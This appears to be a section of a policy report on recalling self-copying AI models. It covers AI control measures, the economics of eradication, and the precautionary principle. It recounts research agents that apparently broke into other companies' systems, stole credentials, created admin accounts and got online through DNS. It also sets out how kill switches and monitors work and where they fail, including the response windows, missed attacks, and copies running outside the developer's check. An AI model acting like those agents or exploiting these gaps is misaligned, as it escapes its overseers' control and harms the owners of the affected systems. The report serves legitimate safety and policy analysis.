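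Stopping the agents was much easier than finding them. They ran commands on computers belonging to Hugging Face and others, but OpenAI was running the models that chose those commands. It ended the tests, shut down six programs that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and blocked outgoing network traffic. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that group of research models was shut down, and it had locked up the weights.

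The agents stole credentials, data and code from other companies, but they depended throughout on models that OpenAI hosted and could switch off, so this was not a recall of self-copied weights. Premise 1 was false in this case because OpenAI controlled the computers running the models. If the agents had installed their own weights on Hugging Face's servers, ending OpenAI's tests would not have stopped those copies.

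The clean-up is still relevant to premise 3. On 29 July, six days after reporting that the models had been shut down, OpenAI found another saved version of a model from the same group still running with little traffic. OpenAI had missed it despite having legal and technical control of all its own machines. A search across many companies would presumably miss more. But Hugging Face removed the attackers from its systems before anyone knew where they came from, so owners can clear their own machines without waiting for anyone to trace an outbreak to its source.

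### Shutdown without waiting for people

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) announced a faster procedure for stopping dangerous agent activity. Other AI systems monitor the agents' written reasoning and alert staff to dangerous behaviour. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI was also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answered, and its eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Constantin's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the company told Democrats in the US House of Representatives much the same.

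OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it made that judgement after it knew what to look for. A real test came in September, when the monitor detected the agent sending messages through the domain name system. The agent ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). This was a great improvement on the earlier nine days, though one agent is easier to trace than an attack by hundreds.

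On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can stop any job that uses a model in its research environment. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), each job attaches its identifier to every request for model output. Before answering, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, the model produces nothing more, even if the rest of the job's code keeps running, so the shutdown does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

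Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds, because the software briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room fails or someone attacks it, the models stop answering until it works again. The Insider reports that this rule already applied to research on the most advanced models and would soon cover the rest. It also reports that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system.

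CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting dangerous activity and allows them another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, an agent has about an hour, and Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to copy a model to a new machine. Unless the monitoring system gave the order automatically, OpenAI would have to rely on its network restrictions to prevent a copy from leaving during that hour.

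Monitors also miss some attacks. Anthropic tested its own monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Axios reports that the monitor missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time. Running it again therefore helps only with the other 12. People designed these attacks for the test, so the figures do not show what share of real misbehaviour a monitor would miss.

Automatic shutdown can prevent a model from escaping, but it can't stop a copy that has already escaped. Control Room stops models because OpenAI's own software checks for authorization before running them. A copy on somebody else's computer would run on software without that check. Extending the method beyond the developer's computers would require building the check into the chip, as in the licensing proposal.

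### Old chips, consumer devices and the misuse of shutdown powers

Chip controls would arrive too late for the millions of AI chips that people already own. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could add location reporting to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that operates them. That would help only if owners installed the update, and smugglers have a strong reason not to. Defenders of chip controls can also reply that old chips will provide a smaller share of computing power each year. If the world's AI computing power doubled annually (an illustrative rate) and every new chip had controls, chips without them would provide at most an eighth of the total after three years.

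This reply is persuasive for the most capable models, which need many good chips at once. It is weaker for small models, because an eighth of the total could still be millions of chips, and each could run a copy. Barnett makes a similar point about AI training, where even a small share of untracked chips can be a large number. He also notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, even though most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

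Consumer devices are harder to control. The television boxes and old games consoles that people have used to run models have no licence to revoke, and a rule for data-centre chips would not cover them. Governments could extend the controls to gaming cards, but that would give them the power to switch off millions of people's personal computers in order to stop a few copies. Supporters of chip controls can concede this gap and still argue that the controls are worth having because they would confine escaped models to slower hardware, which would suppress the copies but not eradicate them. The gap will grow as small models improve, unless the controls change.

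Any system that can switch off many computers is itself dangerous. A government could use it against a newspaper or a rival state, and criminals could demand a ransom for not using it. AI agents might also attack the controls. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a cluster in the research environment that was supposed to contain them. If chips stop whenever the licensing service fails, an attacker who disables that service can halt hospitals' and banks' AI systems along with the escaped copies. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten one another's AI projects with sabotage, so a state is unlikely to buy chips that a rival can turn off.

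Designers could reduce these dangers by requiring several organisations in different countries to approve a mass shutdown, letting each licence last for some days after the service fails, and giving owners a quick way to appeal. But each safeguard slows a recall. A licence that lasts a week without renewal protects a hospital from a short failure, but also gives an escaped copy a week to move to a machine that doesn't require one. Control Room avoids most of this conflict because OpenAI can stop its own research whenever it likes, with few consequences for anyone else.

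Monitoring also intrudes on privacy and costs money. A provider that searched for small models would have to look closely at what its customers run, including work on medical records or company secrets. Less intrusive checks are possible for large users. A location report reveals only where a chip is, and identity checks could apply only to customers who rent many chips. But these checks would miss a model that fits on one card, so finding such copies would require the more intrusive search. Monitoring was expensive for OpenAI even on its own servers, where customer privacy was not the obstacle. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it covers.

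## Cost, jurisdiction and political will

Responders may know how to stop every copy of an escaped model and still not do it. Removing the copies might cause more damage than leaving them, and some of the machines will belong to people or governments that refuse to help. These difficulties are greatest for the drastic measures Barnett mentions, electromagnetic pulses and a global internet shutdown. He took them from *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND.

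### Measures that one country could take alone

Vermeer considered only measures with global reach that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. He assumed that the AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and that it was an imminent and catastrophic threat. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he said that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering how well they would work.

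A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires on the ground. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, possibly enough to destroy small components connected to it. One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The atmosphere would also need an unknown amount of time to recover between explosions.

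Even then, many of the computers might survive. A metal-sided building without windows weakens the field tenfold, and modern electronics often have some protection against static electricity. Power grids may be more vulnerable, but people would need electricity to fight whatever was left of the AI. Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer doubts the option is viable. He thinks that if responders know where the AI is running, they would do better to cut the power there.

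The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to stop the copies from spreading and coordinating, without destroying them. Data crosses the internet along routes that networks announce to each other. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the United States would need to control almost all of these companies at the same time, and most of them are probably outside the country.

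The domain name system might be easier to shut down. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine of these organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. However, many other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day. An AI that had saved the numerical addresses it needed could do without the system.

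Responders could also cut physical connections. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still carry some traffic. The disruption would probably hinder the transfer of weights more than short messages between agents.

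Banks, emergency services, traffic control and the armed forces all depend on the internet, so shutting it down would do great economic harm and endanger people. Responders would also have to organise the search for the remaining copies without it.

Vermeer's other option is specialised software that spreads between computers as the rogue AI does. "Digital vermin" would run useless calculations to keep processors too busy for the rogue AI to use. A "hunter/killer AI" would break into infected machines and delete the copies. Either could in principle reach any machine that the rogue AI could, with less damage to infrastructure than a pulse or an internet shutdown.

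Nobody has built such a tool for this purpose, and software that spreads by itself is hard to control. The Morris worm of 1988 and the NotPetya attack of 2017 both had wider effects than their creators expected. Vermeer suggests building a kill switch into the vermin, but the rogue AI might find and use it. A hunter may need a lot of independence to defeat an AI that has no restrictions, and people might then lose control of it too, leaving them with a second self-copying AI to recall. However, the hunter's owners could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from many scattered devices.

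Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other options, though highly speculative. He imagines using them first, because they cannot follow copies across a network that no longer works, then restricting the internet, and keeping the electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. His paper gives good reasons to doubt that one country could rescue the world by a sudden, drastic act. It barely covers slower or more selective recalls, which he deliberately excluded.

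### When leaving the copies alone looks cheaper

A government that can remove the copies still has to decide whether the result is worth the damage. Let *h* be the yearly cost of living with the copies, including the harm they do and the work of keeping their numbers down. Let *r* be the rate at which the government discounts future costs, *s* the chance that removal succeeds, and *C* its full cost, including the damage to everyone else. If success would end the yearly cost permanently, removal is worthwhile when

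*s* × *h*/*r* > *C*

Suppose the copies cost $200 million a year indefinitely, the discount rate is 4 per cent and an attempt to remove them has an even chance of success. The present value of the cost is $5 billion, so the attempt is worth up to $2.5 billion. If shutting down the internet would cost tens of billions, the government should tolerate the copies.

If the copies also had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected cost would rise by $1 billion a year, and removal would be worth up to $15 billion. Nobody knows how to estimate that chance reliably, so two governments with the same evidence could reasonably make opposite decisions. The cost of removal is also much easier to see, because it comes at once and voters will blame whoever ordered the removal, while the disaster may never happen.

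Governments have faced similar choices about diseases that had become rare. *Towards the endgame and beyond*, a paper on eliminating infectious diseases, explains that people have less reason to get vaccinated as their risk of infection falls. Local priorities may also differ from global ones. In Ethiopia, famine was a much bigger problem than the mild form of smallpox circulating there.

In 2006, critics of the polio campaign proposed a compromise in which parts of it would be folded into ordinary immunisation programmes once there were 500 or fewer cases a year, according to *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative*. *Modelling the health impact and cost-effectiveness of lymphatic filariasis eradication* points out that eradication is all-or-nothing, so a failed attempt may waste resources. The campaign continued anyway, and in 2012 the World Health Assembly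 called for it to be completed as an emergency.

Suppression without eradication may make even more sense for AI copies than for diseases. In *Global Disease Eradication*, the economist Scott Barrett counts the end of vaccination among the benefits of eradicating a disease. Removing every running copy of an open-weight model would bring no such saving, because the monitoring would have to continue. It would therefore remove only part of *h* in the formula above.

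A government could therefore sensibly tolerate a small, quiet population of weak agents. But it would have to keep checking that they remained few and weak, and the budget for that monitoring would be easy to cut after years without harm.

### Machines in other people's hands

Police generally need the owner's consent or legal authority to enter a private computer, and that authority usually ends at the border, as the FBI's did when it deleted PlugX. An owner may also have good reason to object, because responders who cannot tell what an agent has changed may have to wipe the whole machine, destroying the owner's data.

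A government that refuses to cooperate is a more serious obstacle. Gruetzemacher writes that responding to an AI established around the world will require either coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty. Barnett's account of limits on AI development suggests where governments might refuse. Some may keep AI chips in secret military data centres and bar inspectors, even if they have nothing to hide. Smuggled chips may not appear in any official record. He thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might deal with a few uncooperative states. However, a threat to attack a major power over copies that have done little harm would not be very credible.

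One refusal matters so much because eradication is a "weakest-link" problem, in which the participant who does least determines the result. Barrett shows why with a standard model of disease. Let *R*₀ be the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If a fraction *p* of the population is immune, that number falls to (1 − *p*)*R*₀. The disease dies out locally if this number is below one, which means *p* must exceed 1 − 1/*R*₀. For polio, *R*₀ is about 6, so a country must immunise about 83 per cent of its people. Every country must pass that threshold, however high the world average is.

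To eliminate AI copies, every country would have to remove them at least as fast as they multiply. Suppose 49 countries remove copies twice as fast as they multiply, and a 50th removes them only half as fast as they multiply. In the simple model from section 4, the copies would die out in the 49 countries but level off at half the suitable machines in the 50th. From there they could keep infecting machines abroad.

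The last country with a disease may also have the least reason to eliminate it. As other countries eliminate the disease, its risk of importing cases falls, so it gains less by doing the same. It also has no reason to count the benefit to other countries. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* distinguishes this case from one in which each country would eliminate the disease if it knew that all the others would. Reassurance is enough in the second case, but a country that would still refuse needs a reward or a penalty. If AI copies in one country mostly attacked computers abroad, its government might have to be paid or pressured to remove them.

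The weakest link in an eradication effort may be unable to act rather than unwilling. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) notes that some countries could not eliminate smallpox without help. *Economics of eradication vs control of infectious diseases* (Barrett, 2004) suggests that the hardest place to eliminate polio might be the Nigerian state of Kano. A later article, *Polio eradication*, places the last pockets of wild virus in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where difficult terrain and politics delayed vaccines.

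Even paying for this help was difficult. Barrett's earlier paper puts the benefits of smallpox eradication at about 90 times its cost, and his 2007 paper at more than 400 times. Yet all donors together contributed less than $200,000 a year in cash during the campaign's first seven years. The intensified campaign of 1967 had an annual budget of $2.4 million, according to Miller, Barrett and Henderson in *Control and Eradication*. *Smallpox and Global Governance* summarises Barrett's explanation that rich countries were free-riding, although each stood to gain.

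The weakest-link problem applies much less to suppression than to eradication. One uncooperative state can prevent the world from removing every copy, but other states can still limit the harm. A country that clears its own machines and fixes their security flaws will usually have fewer copies to deal with, even if its neighbour does nothing.

### Finding out who is responsible

RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency to test how American officials might respond to a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs, each with different participants, and 50 people took part. Seventeen were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. They played the senior officials who advise the president on national security and had two hours to recommend a response.

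At the start, a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks had occurred around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, participants learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were now spreading worldwide and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

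The participants' preferred response depended on who they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they might want China in an international coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to confront China while asking for its close cooperation, so acting on a wrong guess could have undermined the response it needed.

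Participants did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, and so could begin before the investigation ended. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. But they didn't know which systems were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. The government would also need information from the owners of the affected networks and help from the companies, some of them foreign, that had made the machines.

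Many participants thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence about real recalls, because RAND had written a scenario in which the agents were already everywhere. The finding about attribution is more informative, since it comes from the participants' own reasoning. It may understate the problem, because the exercise gave participants a definite answer after a week.

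Waiting for certainty can be expensive, because evidence of serious harm is usually weakest at the beginning, when removal is cheapest. Suppose it costs $500 to clean a machine and the copies double every ten days. Removing 1,000 copies would cost $500,000. If nobody acted for 100 days, there would be about a million copies, and removing them would cost about $500 million.

Gruetzemacher suggests preparing automatic "circuit-breakers", like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. These could act before officials agreed on what was happening. He intends them mainly for accidents, such as AI systems that interact too quickly for people to supervise. He prefers a planned series of stronger measures against an AI that deliberately resists control, with officials authorising each one in turn. This allows more judgement but takes longer.

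### Depending on the infrastructure that hosts the copies

Officials may hesitate even after they know who is responsible, because the copies use the same power, networks and data centres as everyone else. In the RAND exercise, participants were unsure what their emergency measures would do to the economy. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care in place before a crisis began.

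Gruetzemacher argues that such preparation would also make leaders more willing to act. If hospitals and food suppliers can manage without a network for a week, shutting it down for a day is a much easier decision. He therefore recommends investing in food supplies, medicine supply chains and spare power capacity. This would help in other disasters too, so governments could justify some of the spending without agreeing about the danger from AI.

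A shutdown may become harder each year as dependence on AI grows. Barnett expects the drawbacks of restricting AI development to become more obvious as businesses, armed forces and ordinary people rely on AI, and he expects AI companies to lobby against restrictions. To reduce that opposition, he would let people keep using existing, safe systems. A recall could likewise leave lawful copies running if responders could tell them from escaped ones. Otherwise, responders might have to shut down a whole data centre, and its customers would have good reason to protest.

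### How serious harm could change the response

The obstacles described so far would matter less if the copies did serious and obvious harm. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* includes a case in which each country gains so much from elimination that all of them choose it without an agreement. A dangerous population of AI agents could create the same incentive. If the copies were attacking a country's hospitals and power stations, its government would want to remove them whatever its neighbours did.

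Fear can also lead rivals to cooperate. Participants in all four runs of the RAND exercise said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue AI. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START arms treaties despite their deep mistrust. However, those treaties took years to negotiate, and a fast-growing population of copies would not leave that long. For this reason, the RAND participants wanted to set up a private channel to China in advance.

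Low political support before a crisis does not show how governments would behave during one. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, RAND asked 24 American experts in early 2025 to assess possible laws and policies. The results suggested that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. But these were preventive measures, and a government that will not pay to prevent a disaster may still spend heavily once one begins.

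Most recalls would also need far less drastic measures than Vermeer's options. Gruetzemacher's mildest class of response consists of closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and using other AI against the rogue one. The next class includes dividing up networks and denying the AI computing power. Only the most severe involves shutting down power and production. If investigators find copies in two data centres, disconnecting those two would cost a tiny fraction of what disconnecting a continent would. Vermeer thinks that plans agreed with other countries in advance could allow quick local and national responses with less damage.

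The eradication of smallpox also supports this more optimistic view. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign, as saying that most countries spent little more on it than they already spent on controlling the disease. They got better results largely by making better use of the health workers they already employed. A recall could likewise rely on the internet providers, software companies and security teams that already deal with malware. These groups would still need new tools against an agent that adapts, but governments would not have to build the whole response from scratch.

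This case for optimism is strongest when the harm is severe, visible and widely shared while the copies are still few enough to remove cheaply. It is weaker if the harm falls mainly on foreigners, or if there is no obvious sign of danger before the disaster. Most copies that governments left alone would probably be as unimportant as the leftover Conficker infections. But an agent that could predict how governments make these decisions would have a reason to do little visible harm until removing it had become very expensive.

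## The value of keeping the option to act later

Once copies have escaped, a government can only try to remove them or live with them. Before they escape, it can delay the risky step until people know more about it. Economists call the extra value of waiting quasi-option value, and they have a method for calculating it. Line 6 of the irreversibility argument says that people must prevent an event they cannot undo, whatever its probability, and this method allows a more careful version of that claim.

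### A choice that works in only one direction

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness or preserve it. The owner can preserve the land this year and still develop it next year, but can't undo development. Arrow and Fisher assumed that people would later learn more about the land's value. Only an owner who has waited can act on that information, so preservation has an extra value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. This is true even if the owner cares only about the average result and not about risk.

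The French economist Claude Henry published a similar finding in the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect". He showed that people take irreversible steps too readily if they treat the average of each uncertain outcome as certain.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy, defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay has this value only if the decision-maker is uncertain, the step is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more.

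### A worked example

Suppose a developer asks a government for permission to publish the weights of a model that might be able to maintain itself. Publishing now would be worth 10 in the first year (the numbers are invented, and the unit could be $100 million). After that, the model proves either good, which is worth a further 50, or bad, which costs 200 because its copies spread and do harm. It has a 90 per cent chance of being good.

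If the government must choose now between permitting publication and forbidding it forever, permission is worth

10 + 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 = 35

Forbidding it is worth nothing, so the government should say yes.

Now suppose that researchers will know within a year whether the model is good or bad. A government that waits loses the first year's 10 but can then permit the model only if it is good. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45, which is 10 more than permitting now.

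Waiting is valuable here only because the government learns something in the meantime. A government that waited a year, learned nothing and then gave permission anyway would still face a 10 per cent chance of losing 200, so it would get 45 − 20 = 25. The quasi-option value is the 20 that learning adds, and it is the most the government should give up in order to wait. If waiting meant giving up 25 instead of 10, permitting now would be worth 50 and waiting would still be worth only 45.

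Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value is distinct from the value of information in general, although one sets a bound on the other. In this example, a government with no prospect of learning would permit the model at once and get 35. The prospect of learning raises the value of its best plan to 45, so the information is worth 10, half the quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, discusses how the concept of option value in investment theory relates to the environmental one. An investor would usually value the option to delay at 10 here, because waiting yields 10 more than acting now.

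The comparison reduces to a short rule. Waiting wins when

*p* × *L* > *D*

where *p* is the chance that the step proves bad, *L* is the loss that waiting would avoid, and *D* is the cost of the delay. With a loss of 200 and a delay that costs 10, waiting wins only if the chance of a bad result is above 5 per cent. At 4 per cent the government should permit the step, even though nobody could undo it. Line 6 is therefore wrong to say "whatever its probability". But if the loss were 20,000, a chance of 0.05 per cent would be enough to justify the wait. When the possible loss is enormous, the threshold can be so low that nobody can tell whether the real risk is above or below it.

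### If a recall is possible but uncertain

So far the example has assumed that nobody can undo a bad release. Suppose instead that the government can attempt a recall of the running copies. The attempt costs 60 and succeeds with probability *q*, and success prevents the whole loss. Permitting now is then worth

10 + 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × [60 + 200 × (1 − *q*)] = 29 + 20*q*

Permitting now is worth more than waiting, which is worth 45, only if *q* is above 0.8. If *q* is below 0.3, the expected saving from a recall is less than the 60 it costs, so the government would not attempt one and permitting now would still be worth 35. If *q* is between 0.3 and 0.8, a recall would be worth attempting after a bad release, but waiting would have been better.

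The required chance of success depends on what the attempt costs:

| Cost of attempting a recall | Chance of success above which permitting now beats waiting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 60% |
| 60 | 80% |
| 90 | 95% |
| 100 or more | No chance is high enough |

A successful recall may also come too late to prevent all the damage. If a quarter of the loss occurs before the last copy stops, permitting now is worth 29 + 15*q*, where *q* is the probability that a recall succeeds. Even if success is certain, permitting now is worth only 44, so waiting is better.

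The case for waiting depends on how likely a recall is to succeed, how much it would cost and how much harm would come first, so both sides have to estimate all three. Someone who wants the government to wait doesn't have to prove that recall is impossible, since a 70 per cent chance of success is too low if the attempt costs 60. For the same reason, a sceptic has to show more than that recall is possible. Estimates of *q* for self-maintaining agents can fall almost anywhere between zero and one, depending on whether people remove copies faster than they multiply.

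### What has to happen during the wait

Delay helps only if people learn something from it in time. Suppose researchers have a probability *t* of finding out during the year whether the model is dangerous, and the government gives permission anyway if they don't. Waiting is then worth 25 + 20*t*, which beats 35 only if *t* is above 0.5. Waiting until they find out is no better if progress is slow. If the chance of an answer is 25 per cent each year, the wait lasts four years on average and loses 40, twice what the answer is worth.

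The value of waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher's result assumes "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Some knowledge about AI models arrives this way. Researchers build better tests, and they can watch a team try to remove copies from a closed network. But if the only way to learn how a population of agents behaves on the real internet is to release one, waiting won't provide that information.

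A developer can often learn from a smaller step. Hanemann found that some conclusions about option value change when people can choose a level of development between none and all. A developer could offer the model as a hosted service for a year and keep the weights private. If this brought 6 of the first year's 10 and still revealed whether the model was dangerous, it would be worth 6 + 45 = 51. That is better than waiting with no release. It is also better than publishing the weights, which would bring 49 even if a recall costing 60 were certain to succeed. The advantage depends on nobody stealing the weights during that year.

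Waiting also works only if no other developer publishes a similar model during the year. If one does, the government can lose the benefit of permitting its own companies' model and suffer the harm anyway. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that another developer publishes and, independently, a 70 per cent chance that researchers learn the answer in time. The chance that waiting works is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, and permitting now is slightly better. A government that can hold back only its own companies therefore has a weaker reason to wait than one in an agreement that covers all the leading developers.

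The prospect of learning does not always favour keeping more options open. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein derived a general condition for when it does, and showed that the condition can fail. Suppose a government can spend 15 now on chip controls that would remove a 10 per cent chance of losing 200. If it will never learn more, it should pay, because the controls prevent an average loss of 20. But suppose it will know next year whether the danger is real, and could then still prevent the loss for 60. Waiting would cost only 6 on average, because there is only a 10 per cent chance that it will have to pay the 60, so the prospect of learning gives it a reason to take less precaution now.

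This happens because the government cannot recover money it spends on the controls, but it can still prevent the harm with next year's measure. If that measure had less than a 55 per cent chance of working, the government should again pay the 15 now. So the effect of future learning on today's precautions also depends on how well people could respond later.

### What delay makes permanent

The law professor Cass Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only forward. If an oil company delays drilling in Alaska for five years, nobody can use the oil during those years. Likewise, if a delayed AI model would have helped researchers find a treatment a year sooner, the deaths of patients during that year can't be undone.

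Precaution can also have irreversible costs of a more ordinary kind. The OECD's example is spending on equipment that has only one use, such as a fishing fleet. Similarly, a chip maker that redesigned its products around government licences could not recover the money if the danger turned out to be small. Rules can also be hard to repeal, though a legislature can at least vote on them again.

These losses belong in the comparison, and they can outweigh the benefit of waiting, as they did in the example where delay lost 25. But their permanence alone doesn't defeat the irreversibility argument, which depends on whether people can still change course. After a year's delay, the government can still permit the model and get most of the benefit, whereas it may be unable to undo a bad release. This difference shrinks if the delay would also close off later options, for example by giving a rival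 a lasting lead.

Sunstein identifies two things that environmentalists may mean by irreversible harm. One is the loss of flexibility, which quasi-option value measures. This loss justifies paying a limited "irreversibility premium" for precautions. The other is the loss of something qualitatively distinctive, such as a species, whose value is not infinite but cannot properly be compared with money. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) applies the same distinction to fields such as public health and medicine.

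The first meaning fits most worries about self-copying. Software surviving on neglected computers is not in itself a distinctive loss, just as the survival of the Conficker worm was not. The second meaning would apply if the copies ended people's ability to govern themselves. That loss would be hard to quantify in a table of payoffs, but anyone who bases an argument on it still has to show that the copies could cause it.

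### Weak and strong precaution

Governments wrote rules for uncertain and irreversible harm long before anyone worried about self-copying models. They usually call these rules the precautionary principle, though the rules differ a great deal. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version is weak because it removes one excuse for inaction without specifying how much governments should do. Almost nobody disputes it, and it cannot support a prohibition by itself.

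Some versions require people to consider irreversible effects before deciding, but don't dictate the decision. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve. Courts have insisted that agencies do this before the commitment, when it can still affect the choice. A similar duty would require AI developers to work out, before publishing weights, whether anyone could stop the copies.

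Stronger versions of the precautionary principle treat uncertainty as a reason to act. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 says that activities should not go ahead when their possible harmful effects are not fully understood. Other versions put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. A developer would then have to prove that a model could not spread or do harm, which is very difficult because a model may fail a test only because the testers used the wrong harness.

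Sunstein rejects the strong principle but defends two narrower ones. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, when a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. An investor might similarly buy land containing gold that is too expensive to mine today. The option may never be used, but it lets its holder act if conditions change. Regulators can still pay too much for it.

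Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special measures against the worst outcomes. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to grasp how large the expected harm from an unlikely catastrophe is. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And regulators sometimes cannot assign probabilities at all, so they cannot do an ordinary calculation of expected harm. The third reason applies to the most dangerous AI agents, because nobody knows the payoffs and probabilities for them that the worked example uses.

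### Choosing by the worst outcome

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes these principles as one way to decide when people cannot assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, or do not know what all of them are. One formal rule for this situation is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

In the worked example, the worst outcome is 10 − 200 = −190 for permitting now and zero for waiting to learn. Waiting is therefore the maximin choice, and would be even if the chance of a bad result were one in a billion. The possibility of a recall does not change this. Even if a recall were certain to work, its cost would make the worst outcome of permitting now 10 − 60 = −50, which is still below zero. If the government tries a recall that might fail, the worst outcome is −250, whether the chance of failure is 1 per cent or 99 per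 cent.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that maximin would be foolish as a general rule, but he borrows from John Rawls three conditions under which using it is reasonable. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must include outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner adds that the dangers must be realistic, so that nobody can block a project just by imagining a disaster.

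How well self-copying meets these conditions depends on the model. Probabilities are missing for the most important event, a disaster caused by agents that nobody can remove. Barnett gives none, and the experiments so far measure only some of the steps towards it. But a small model spread across television boxes would have so little computing power that its worst effects are fairly predictable, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works better there than maximin.

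A particular measure may meet the condition about gains, but precaution against self-copying in general does not. A government would give up very little by forbidding people to release agents designed to spread without permission. If it forbade the publication of every model with 27 billion weights, it would give up research, products and some independence from a few large companies, which many people care about a great deal.

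The outcome is unacceptable only if the copies can do something terrible, and self-copying alone does not give them that ability. The cautious option must also avoid unacceptable outcomes. Barnett thinks enforcing international limits on AI might, in extreme cases, require military force against another country's AI development. If that could start a war between nuclear powers, both options have a terrible worst case, and maximin no longer clearly supports precaution.

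Jeroen Hopster, a philosopher who writes about climate uncertainty, finds wide agreement that precaution is warranted only against realistic possibilities, but it is hard to decide what counts as realistic. Autonomous replication by small models probably counts, since Anthropic expected it by the end of 2026. For an agent to spread worldwide, defeat every attempt to suppress it and then cause a catastrophe, several further steps are needed, and no experiment has shown that they can happen together. Some people would call that scenario realistic because no known obstacle rules it out, while others would want evidence for each step.

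Maximin is therefore most defensible as a reason not to release a model that can both maintain itself and cause catastrophic harm, provided the precaution sacrifices little and doesn't create a comparable danger. This is a much narrower argument than one against self-copying in general. Critics of Gardiner's approach similarly object that, in other areas, his conditions are so demanding that few real decisions meet them.

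*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. Someone may be unable to assign precise probabilities and prefer to assume unfavourable ones, or they may give more weight to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities. For self-copying, the first reason will weaken as researchers measure how fast copies spread and how fast people can remove them. The second would remain, but it is an attitude to risk, and citizens can reasonably differ over how cautious their government should be on their behalf.

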